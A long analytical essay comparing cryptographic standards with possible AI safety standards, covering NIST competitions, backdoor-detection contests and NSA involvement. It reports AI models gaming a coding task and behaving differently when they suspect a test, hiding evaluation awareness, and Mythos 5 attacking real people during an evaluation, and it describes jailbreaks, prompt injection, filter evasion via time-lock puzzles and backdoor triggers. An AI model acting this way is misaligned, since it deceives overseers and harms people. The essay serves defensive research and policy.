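Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, define a general game for AI systems. The attacker chooses a prompt and any accompanying material, the model responds, and a rule decides whether the response was valid. For the property "refuses to help build a biological weapon", the game might go as follows:

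1. The developer fixes one version of the model and its safeguards.
2. The attacker gets a budget of time, computing power and questions.
3. The attacker questions the model and hands in its answers.
4. A judge decides whether the answers give meaningful help toward a weapon.

The first step mostly carries over. A hash of the weights and settings would identify the tested version exactly, but developers would have to stop changing it during the test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position* that companies often update their models without telling anyone, so researchers can't repeat each other's experiments.

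A standard could also limit the attacker's time and number of questions, for example to 100 hours and 10,000 questions. This would be just as exact as a cryptographic limit, although cryptographers can count operations and an AI tester also has to allow for the attacker's skill. Rando and colleagues see the lack of limits on attackers as a serious obstacle. In older research on image recognition, an attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels, whereas any text might get past a chatbot's safeguards. But the encryption game doesn't limit the attacker's choice of messages either. A game that tests only one model would also miss an attacker who splits a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions and puts some of them to a different model.

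The judge is the biggest problem. Villa and colleagues call their rule for valid answers "not implementable", meaning that nobody can write a program that applies it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 bases its threshold for biological and chemical risk on whether a model could "meaningfully help" someone with basic training make a known weapon. Two expert panels could disagree about what that means, and they can't build the weapon to resolve the disagreement.

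Developers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the answer is useless. Attackers can also fool the judge, and a safeguard that works like the judge may get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same things.

The right answer also depends on who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable, which has strong restrictions on biology, while approved biomedical researchers can apply for Mythos. The same answer to a biology question could therefore be a safety failure in Fable but appropriate in Mythos.

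Testers could avoid the judge by giving the model a random password and telling it to keep the password secret. Anyone could check whether the attacker got the password. But a model that guards a password well might still reveal dangerous biological information, so this test would not measure the risk people worry about.

A useful definition of safety must also exclude models that refuse everything. Encryption must similarly let the key's owner recover the message, and a computer can check exactly whether it does. For AI, someone has to judge whether the model is still useful. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's safeguards block some harmless requests.

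Villa and colleagues measure two things. The first is p, the minimum rate of valid answers to prompts written without access to the model. The second is the attacker's advantage, which is the rate of invalid answers under attack minus the ordinary failure rate, 1 − p. If a model normally fails 2% of the time and an attacker raises this to 30%, the advantage is 28 percentage points. An attacker would have zero advantage against a model that always failed, so a standard would also have to set a minimum for p.

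### What proofs can do for AI

No one has a reduction showing that getting a chatbot to help with a weapon is at least as hard as solving a famous mathematical problem. Villa and colleagues prove the more modest result that if one system proposes useful answers, a second reliably rejects harmful ones, and each meets its own game-based security definition, then the combination is secure too. This would let developers work on the two systems separately, but they don't yet know how to build a second system that meets its definition.

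Cryptographic proofs have also exposed limits on AI safeguards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that some models can't have a reliable prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. The attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of computing to open. One such puzzle requires squaring a number millions of times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two secret primes. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. The model has time to open the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

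The model in this proof is contrived, as Ball and colleagues admit, so the result doesn't show that filters on today's products fail. A developer can also check the model's answers, and a plain recipe for a weapon is easy to recognize. Their separate result about filtering answers covers only cases where the harm is hard to see, such as a complicated business plan with hidden terms that exclude certain customers. Still, the proofs are a good reason not to write a standard that relies on a low-compute prompt filter alone.

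### Published defenses rarely last

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses meant to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier, all just accepted at a leading machine learning conference. They broke six completely and one partly. Two years later Carlini and others broke 13 more.

Defenses for language models have done no better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defenses against either jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) or prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email). Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

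The original tests were too easy because many reused a fixed list of old attacks, which a developer can block without stopping new ones. Nasr and colleagues instead wrote programs that proposed attacks, scored the results and used the best ones to make better attacks. Two defenses that gave the model extra instructions let through as few as 1% of the old attacks but more than 95% of the new ones. A contest with over 500 human participants also produced 265 successful attacks on one of these defenses and 178 on the other.

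Cryptographers break many designs too, including about half of the entries in NIST's post-quantum competition. But some ciphers have survived decades of attacks, so NIST had something to standardize. AI researchers have few defenses with a comparable record.

The image research also shows that defining a security problem exactly is not enough to solve it. The 8-out-of-255 rule specified what was being tested, what the attacker could do and how to tell whether an attack had succeeded, yet Rando and colleagues say that the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. NIST could write a precise requirement for AI and find that no product met it.

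Safeguards have improved, however. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, describes how long the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request. The time rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, though the testers still got past every system they tried. In cryptographic terms, a 40-fold increase adds about five bits of security. This measure is probably the closest thing AI safety has to a security level, but it depends on the testers' skill.

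Developers more often report success rates on their own test conversations. These rates are useful for comparing models but don't reduce to one number. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in long conversations about surveillance.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a good test measures only how a model behaves during the test. Encryption software normally processes a test message like any other, but recent AI models often detect that they are being tested, and some behave differently as a result.

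peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick, tentative experiment on one artificial task. But if the effect is common, a laboratory whose tests are easy to recognize could underestimate cheating by a factor of five.

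Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal states, to look for the effect of evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or whether it got better or worse.

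Testers can't rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding this awareness.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a British cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore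 advise testers to take bad behavior seriously even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

This weakens laboratory evidence, but the game itself is no less exact, because a model that fails only outside the laboratory has still failed. Even thousands of trials without a failure bound the failure rate only under test conditions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyzes a more extreme case, in which an attacker watches the certification and changes tactics afterward. Tests before release can give only limited guarantees against such an attacker, so regulators would also need monitoring after release. Developers still can't guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

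### Cryptography is less exact than it looks

The comparison so far makes cryptography look more certain than it is, because cryptographic reductions depend on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption "shaky", and Anthropic's lattice results have since weakened one of them in theory. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) replies that confidence should come from how well a system withstands scrutiny and adapts to new discoveries. People could judge AI safeguards in the same way.

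Cryptographers also standardized encryption before they had a good definition of security. The DES standard came out five years before Goldwasser and Micali's game and contained no formal definition. It worked because everyone could recognize the most serious failure, which was someone finding the key. This suggests that AI standards don't have to wait for a complete theory, as long as people can recognize a clear failure.

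The 1982 definition was too narrow for some uses because it assumes the attacker can't send altered messages to the key's owner. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Labs showed how to decrypt a recorded web session by sending the server about a million altered messages and watching its error replies. Cryptographers had already written a stronger definition that covers such attacks, but the web's security protocol used an older encryption method that didn't meet it.

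Products with sound algorithms can also leak keys through timing or bad random numbers. So even in cryptography, an exact specification covers only part of what users need. That part is still very valuable, and some areas of AI could have equivalent specifications now.

### Which AI topics could a standard cover?

The table sorts topics by whether a standard could define failure in a way that rival experts could check. "Now" doesn't mean every product would pass.

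| Topic | What would count as failure | Main difficulty | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights | An unauthorized person obtains them | Insiders and faulty software | Now |
| Signing content and model files | A forged signature passes the check | People can remove signatures | Now |
| Limiting an agent's permissions | The agent performs a forbidden action | Choosing what to forbid | Now |
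| Privacy of a single training record | An attacker can tell whether the model trained on it | More privacy makes the model less useful | Now |
| Resisting prompt injections | The agent carries out the attacker's task | Few defenses last | Later |
| Watermarking AI text | Someone removes the mark but keeps the meaning | Defining "the same meaning" | Later |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | An attacker recovers it | It overlaps with ordinary science | Later |
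| Refusing help with weapons | Experts find that an answer gave real help | Experts may disagree | Later, in part |
| Behaving well when unobserved | The model acts differently outside tests | Nobody can test it directly | Perhaps never |
| Harmlessness in general | No agreed answer | People disagree about harm | Perhaps never |

Model weights are stored as files, so a standard can require encryption, approved hardware and a list of people with access. It can also limit how fast data leaves the system. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy it over the network, which gives security staff time to notice. A network limit wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so the standard would have to cover physical security too.

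Signing is even closer to what NIST already does. A camera or an AI company can sign a picture with an approved algorithm, and anyone can then check that the file hasn't changed. The signature doesn't show that the picture is truthful, and a missing signature proves nothing, because taking a screenshot removes it. Watermarks are meant to survive screenshots, but Ball and colleagues note that nobody can yet build a fully provable one, partly because it would have to survive any edit that keeps the meaning.

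Permissions are easy to specify if ordinary software enforces them. A company can block its AI agent from emailing anyone outside the firm, and the block works no matter what the model has read. Villa and colleagues warn against using a second language model to write such rules during a task, because an attacker may be able to manipulate that model too. It is also easy to tell whether a prompt injection attack succeeded, since the agent either sent the forbidden email or didn't. Prompt injection still belongs under "later" because a standard also needs a defense that works.

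Privacy for training data can be defined by a game that closely resembles the one for encryption. The attacker supplies all but one of the training records and two candidates for the last one. The developer flips a coin to choose a candidate, trains the model with it, and lets the attacker guess which one was used. A technique called differential privacy limits the attacker's probability of guessing correctly to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), where ε is the technique's privacy parameter. This limit is about 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99% for ε = 5. In 2025, NIST published guidance on evaluating these guarantees.

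Differential privacy still requires someone to choose ε, which limits how much any one training record can affect the model. Villa and colleagues prove that if an attacker could do no better than guess whether a particular picture was used in training, a model trained on pictures of cats and dogs couldn't learn to tell them apart. Roughly, if changing one picture makes no detectable difference, then changing all of them one at a time makes almost none either. The guarantee also covers individual records, not facts that appear in many of them. As Rando and colleagues point out, a model can learn the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews without training on the book.

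Removing knowledge from a model was once an exactly defined problem too. Researchers wanted a model that nobody could distinguish from one that had never seen a particular record, and a developer could always achieve this by retraining without that record. The goal has since expanded to removing whole subjects, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. A standard might eventually list specific tasks the model must fail and others it must still do well. The same approach could make part of the weapons refusal test exact, with experts judging the answers that the list doesn't cover.

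Good behavior when unobserved might move out of the last group if researchers learn to read a model's intentions reliably from its internal states. Research is less likely to help with harmlessness in general, because people disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock or argue for an extreme political view, and no experiment can show who is right.

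## Who holds the expertise in each field

Most of the people who test NIST's cryptographic standards don't work for NIST. Anyone can download a published design and look for flaws. In frontier AI, the companies that build the models also have most of the means of testing them, and everyone else depends on the access they allow. In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, and the companies kept the details secret.

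### In cryptography, a laptop may be enough

About a dozen people wrote NIST's 2022 report on its first post-quantum choices. A team that small could run a competition with 69 candidates because outsiders did most of the attacking. Beullens broke Rainbow on a laptop, and Castryck and Decru broke SIKE on a single processor core. They needed only the published specifications, and other experts could repeat the attacks.

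The NSA has far more people, but outsiders can't judge how much they know. Soghoian notes that the agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. The last American code-breaking successes on detailed public record date from the Second World War, and the Snowden documents revealed little about code-breaking. One of the few known examples of the NSA's expertise is differential cryptanalysis, which it knew about roughly 15 years before academics published it. Outsiders can't tell whether it still has such a lead.

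The NSA can read every public paper while keeping its own discoveries secret. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks this process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover mathematical attacks on cryptography. NIST therefore needs the public cryptography community as a check on the NSA, a lesson it learned from Dual EC.

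### In AI, testers need the model

AI companies have most of the computing power and much of the talent. In North America, about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from about 20% in 2004. In 2024, Meta planned to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by year's end, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68 graphics chips for all its work.

Government institutes started small. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists $10 million and about a dozen staff for the American institute that became CAISI. The British one had about £100 million to last until 2030 and dozens of researchers, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Neither institute had regulatory powers. Some critics worried that working closely with companies might make the institutes less impartial. An institute does have a reason to go easy on a company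 if it needs that company's goodwill to see its next model. NIST never had this problem with AES, because entrants had to disclose their ciphers in full before NIST would consider them.

Even the NSA has depended on a company's program for access to an AI model. Defense One (2026) cited an official as saying that the agency's red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos. The teams had been authorized to use the model through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access and later grew to include about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

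University researchers have done productive work on models whose weights are public. Zou and colleagues developed their strings of meaningless characters on such models before trying them on commercial chatbots. But a company can close the account of someone who tries to get past its safeguards, a risk that researchers attacking AES did not face. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who test safeguards in good faith.

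### What the labs found

Anthropic followed cryptographic tradition fairly closely with its lattice papers, showing them to several CIRG members before publication. Meanwhile, rumors spread that AI had broken encryption. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, because a weaker mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break a product. Once the papers were out, anyone could see why the attack was impractical.

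Anthropic and OpenAI handled their other findings very differently. In a joint statement on December 5, they said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in programming errors that a software update could fix. The companies said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

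Some of the field's best-known experts have therefore had to guess. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, infers that some elliptic curves are weaker than people thought. He doubts that AI has made progress on factoring, because the NSA still accepts large RSA keys. His view conflicts with the warning about RSA from Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had been briefed.

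Knudsen's mistaken attack on Twofish lasted two days because other people could check it. But only people who have seen the new findings can settle this disagreement, and Soghoian understands that they have promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they talked. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, named no affected algorithm in its one statement.

Valsorda finds the lattice papers somewhat reassuring because they show that the labs have been attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and he thinks the impractical result is the best they found. The papers would be stronger evidence if the labs published everything. The labs have also said directly that the new standards are unaffected, which helps, but outsiders have to trust them.

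The companies could let outsiders test part of their claim without revealing the method. Someone could generate a key pair on a smaller elliptic curve and challenge a company to find the private key. Anyone could check the answer with one quick calculation. This would work only if the attack is practical at that size, and adversaries would also learn how strong the attack is.

### What the press has reported about the NSA

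On December 3 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (summarized in Faisal 2026). The agency reportedly also wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with it.

Reuters followed with an account from two anonymous sources, which appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It adds that Google stopped nearly all its cryptography research in November, and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The sources said the NSA was considering three further restrictions:

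- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking discoveries made with AI.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google didn't respond to its questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. His remark supports government control but doesn't confirm a pause.

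VandeHei (2026) also reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. The three accounts make it very likely that the administration made the request, although the journalists may have shared some sources.

VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that "the administration has rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name a source for this or identify the models. When interstice (2026) copied the article to the forum LessWrong, they wrote in their introduction that the NSA itself had rejected models, but the article attributes the rejections to the administration.

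| Claim | Evidence as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Confirmed by the companies and the NSA |
| The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards | The companies' public statement, which outsiders can't check |
| The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research | Anonymous sources in more than one news report |
| Google paused its research too | Two anonymous sources |
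| The NSA may require clearances and a first look | The same two sources |
| The administration rejected or pulled back AI models | One article, with no named source |
| Common 256-bit elliptic curves are much weaker than thought | Valsorda's inference and Schneier's unnamed source |

### Who would lose access

A US security clearance normally requires citizenship. If the reported rule had applied to earlier work on cryptography, it would have excluded the Belgians who designed AES and the researchers in Leuven who broke SIKE. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

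Learning about a weakness before most users would give the NSA a conflict of interest. While those users remained unaware, it could organize repairs or read other people's messages, and outsiders would have no way to tell which it was doing.

A similar change may be under way in the testing of AI models. Congress kept the NSA from running civilian computer security in 1987, but according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, an executive order lets the agency's director decide when to share the government's assessments of frontier models with developers and researchers. The letter argues that open findings benefit later research.

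One practical argument for involving the NSA is that, according to VandeHei, it is the only federal agency with enough skilled people to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. That probably underrates CAISI, which found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but the NSA certainly knows more about code-breaking. The NSA could contribute that knowledge without deciding who else may see the results. If the government rejects a model and keeps its reasons secret, other developers can't learn from the decision, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the test was any good.

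### Goldwasser's argument against slowing the research

Goldwasser supports coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepts that people may need to delay publishing a dangerous flaw. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

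The timing supports her. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. US agencies have until 2030 to move even their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement. A pause covering that move would have to last years, and foreign researchers would probably find the same weaknesses long before it ended. Meanwhile, American defenders would know less about which systems to replace first.

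The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If they are right, research can be dangerous even when nobody publishes it, and Goldwasser's distinction is less clear than it seems. A short pause would be reasonable while companies secure their findings, after which they can protect the results without halting the work.

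Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement, and say they are adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could hurt the academics who have done most of the public testing. A model found the improved attack on seven-round AES, and AI may soon be the best tool for this kind of work. University cryptographers would then have a weaker version than the companies, and possibly a weaker one than a foreign intelligence agency.

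Checking an attack is still easy, because anyone with the right training can follow a published argument and a program such as Lean can check a proof. Researchers outside the labs can still judge what the labs publish, but they may no longer be able to find the most important flaws on their own. NIST's open competitions relied on outsiders both to find flaws and to judge published work.

### Could outsiders with access do the academics' job in AI?

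Outsiders such as Zou and colleagues now do part of this job for products on the market. Doing it for unreleased models is harder, because a company has to choose who gets access.

A small expert panel like CIRG could help, but it would probably miss things. An organizer choosing 21 experts in advance might not have included anyone who knew the theorem that broke SIKE. Project Glasswing suggests that a company can manage early access for many more than 21 people. But its participants used the model to improve cybersecurity, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would let 150 organizations look for faults in the model itself.

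Evaluators also need to keep their access after they publish unfavorable results. Cryptographers could embarrass NIST and still have the specification, but an evaluator who embarrasses an AI company may not get access to its next model. A company could agree by contract to provide access to several future models regardless of the results, or a law could require it to.

Testers who check whether a model will help with biological weapons can't safely publish a successful attack. They can report the number of attempts and how often they succeeded, but readers can't check the model's answers themselves. A second team with the same access could repeat the test and publish its own figures, but only if the company kept the tested version of the model available and unchanged.

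## What an open competition for AI safety could look like

An outside tester needs a company's permission to examine its unreleased models, but a contest organizer can build its own test models. NIST did this for TrojAI, a US program to detect AI models that someone has secretly tampered with. TrojAI's contests began in 2020 and are probably the closest AI equivalent to NIST's cryptographic competitions.

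### TrojAI and the search for hidden triggers

A tampered model behaves normally until it meets a trigger the attacker chose. For example, a model that reads road signs might misread one type of sign whenever a small red shape appears on it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid several research teams to develop ways to detect such triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes how NIST and its partners tested these methods. They produced 19,264 models, about half of them with triggers, and released some for practice.

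The teams submitted programs that examined a model and returned the probability that someone had tampered with it. NIST ran the programs on hidden models, using machines with no internet connection, so nobody could solve the problem by hand. Outsiders could enter too, though fewer did than the organizers had hoped.

NIST had to change the scoring because the original rule penalized confident mistakes so heavily that teams improved their scores by avoiding extreme probabilities, without detecting any more triggers. It switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program gets 1.

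The results varied a lot. One team's method, which looked for unusual statistics in a model's weights, scored 0.99 on two sets of malware detectors but 0.72 on a third. In an early round on language models, the best programs from four teams all scored a perfect 1, but the test set had only 12 models, whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When analysts tried the same programs on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst did no better than guessing. Programs often learned the quirks of one round. They also raised false alarms about clean models that had picked up trigger-like weaknesses by accident.

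In later rounds, teams had to remove triggers. A team's score was the share of the trigger's success it eliminated times the share of the model's accuracy it preserved. If a trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 72%, the score was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The best score on a late-2024 leaderboard for language models was 0.52. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and say large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

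TrojAI produced public datasets and software, but it didn't lead to a standard. That seems right, because a standard based on those perfect scores would have given buyers false confidence.

### Face recognition tests and prize contests

NIST's face recognition tests also use hidden data. A 2019 report on them covered 189 programs from 99 developers. NIST found that many of the programs wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or Black than when they were white. NIST didn't pick a winner, and no standard specifies which program buyers should use, but in 2024 ISO published a standard for measuring such differences between groups. An AI safety competition could likewise produce a standard test even if no product deserved to become the standard.

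A 2022 contest, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, gave entrants a reason to attack. It had five tracks over two rounds. In one track, entrants predicted which neural networks contained triggers, and the organizers scored the predictions against hidden answers. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) describes another track, with a $50,000 reward, in which entrants submitted tampered networks and the hardest to detect won. A final round then tested detectors on networks made with the winning method. The contest didn't produce a standard either, but it came closer than TrojAI to the rivalry that made the AES competition work.

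Reese and colleagues also describe a 2024 contest to make triggers understandable to people. Entrants studied one image model with 16 triggers, four of them secret, and submitted pictures meant to reveal each trigger. The organizers showed the pictures to 100 people, who had to pick the right trigger from eight options. Because the organizers knew the answers, they could easily score something as vague as "understandable".

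### A competition to detect tampered models

Detecting tampered language models would be a good first goal for a NIST competition, because the people who plant the triggers in the test models know the right answers. Detection would also help agencies and companies that download models or buy them from suppliers they can't fully check.

NIST would publish draft requirements and hold a workshop, as it did for AES, and then call for two kinds of entry. Defenders would submit a detection program with its source code, a full specification, an analysis of its weaknesses and a promise to charge no royalties. Attackers would submit tampered models. To prevent cheating, each attacker would publish a hash of the trigger combined with random text. The hash would keep the trigger secret during the round. Afterward, the attacker would disclose the trigger and the text, so anyone could confirm that the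 trigger was the original one and that it worked.

**The criteria.** The main score would be the share of tampered models that a program caught while wrongly flagging at most 1% of clean ones. ROC-AUC doesn't show how much false alarms matter when tampering is rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a trigger, and a program catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of clean models. Only about one in 12 flagged models would have a trigger. Programs should therefore name the trigger they suspect, so that a buyer can try it. If the trigger works on a supposedly clean model, NIST should count that as a discovery, not a false alarm. Each program would also have a fixed computing limit.

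NIST would need several families of reference models from different developers, or the detection programs would become tuned to one developer's models. It would publish some models for practice, use others for scoring and hold back a third set to check whether programs had become tuned to the scoring set. To be 95% confident that a program wrongly flags fewer than 1% of clean models, NIST would have to run it on about 300 clean models without a single false alarm. TrojAI's largest test set for language models had 136 models, clean and tampered together, none with more than 9 billion parameters. NIST would need much more computing power than the handful of graphics chips on TrojAI's test server.

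After the first round, NIST would publish all the detection programs, and attackers would have three months to build models that evaded them. The hidden models for the second round would be built using the most successful methods. The attack period matters because many AI defenses have looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Defenders could also attack one another's programs. NIST should pay for university teams' computing, since a laptop would rarely be enough.

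NIST would select programs mainly by their results against the most effective attack, because a real attacker would use that one. It would then consider cost, simplicity and performance on unfamiliar models. NIST could choose two programs that work in different ways, because in TrojAI, combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from a single team.

**Publication and reopening.** NIST would publish the winning method as a Special Publication listing the sizes and types of model it covered. The publication would expire after 18 months unless the method passed again on newer models. Anyone could challenge the method at any time by submitting a model with a sealed trigger, a procedure that people who found flaws in Dual EC did not have. If the method repeatedly failed to detect such models, NIST would deprecate it for that type of model and open a new round.

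Even a successful method couldn't certify that a model was free of backdoors. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with access to the weights. Buyers would still need records of where a model came from and limits on what it could do. The standard would be worth having because it would make tampering harder and more expensive, but its published text should state plainly that it can't guarantee a model has no backdoor.

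### Four years for AES, about one for AI

AES took just over four years from the formal call to the final standard, and almost five from the first announcement. An AI competition would have to be much faster. The schedule below is demanding but probably possible.

| Stage | AES | Detecting tampered models |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the requirements | 8 months | 2 months |
| Receiving entries | 11 months | 3 months |
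| First round of attacks | 12 months | 3 months |
| Second round of attacks | 14 months | 3 months |
| Draft, comments and approval | 14 months | 2 months |
| Total | Almost 5 years | 13 months |

Less time for attacks means less confidence in the winner. But a mistake would be easier to fix than one in AES, because two agencies can check their models with different programs, and either can switch without telling the other.

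Models would still change during those 13 months. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a new test called Zero Energy, in which a model tries to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards turned off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Zero Energy therefore can't show whether the next model is better. TrojAI also lagged behind changes in models, on a larger scale. It started with image classifiers in 2020 and didn't hold a round on large language models until 2024.

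An AI standard should therefore specify how to make and score new tests, rather than prescribe a fixed set. For each new generation of models, NIST could rerun the last stage of the competition in a few weeks, using new triggers.

### Choosing a winner without a right answer

Judging would be much harder if NIST asked for, say, the best plan for keeping advanced models honest. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs for which the researchers were strongly confident about which proposal was better.

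Even on these pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the chosen answer only 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so this is barely distinguishable from chance. Judges in a real competition would also face the close calls that the study filtered out, so they would probably agree less often.

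NIST relied on judgment in the AES competition too, but it was choosing among five ciphers that nobody could break. If judges chose the wrong safety plan, it might not work at all. NIST should therefore leave such questions to ordinary research funding, which can support several plans at once.

Tests for dangerous capabilities fall somewhere in between. Entrants could submit cheap tests of whether a model could help a novice do laboratory work, and NIST could score each test by how well it predicted the results of later uplift studies. Those studies would give the judges a right answer to score against, but they would be slow and expensive. With only a few models, an entrant could also win by luck. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so if 120 entrants guessed at random, on average one would get the order exactly right. NIST would need results from many models before it could trust a winner.

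### Dangerous details and borrowed models

A competition on tampered models can mostly avoid dangerous information. The planted behavior can be harmless, such as printing a certain phrase, so NIST could publish every trigger afterward. A program that finds harmless behavior might miss real sabotage, though, so NIST should also test the finalists on a small secret set of models with more realistic behavior. Publishing the best ways to hide triggers would help real attackers, but that risk is worth taking before anyone relies on the standard, because defenders need to know those methods. Once agencies depend on the standard, researchers who find a new method should report it to NIST first and publish it after a fixed delay.

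For tests of biological or chemical capabilities, entrants could share the questions only with NIST and a second laboratory. Most experts then couldn't check the questions for mistakes, and that kind of open review was part of what made AES trustworthy.

The companies that own the best models would also be natural entrants. A competition could start with models whose weights are public, but a method that works on those might fail on frontier models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how useful a developer's cooperation can be. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, got access to the model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the model's release. OpenAI supplied several versions, including one without any biological safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version with its external filters off rarely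 refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then provided an updated version that refused every such request in the test.

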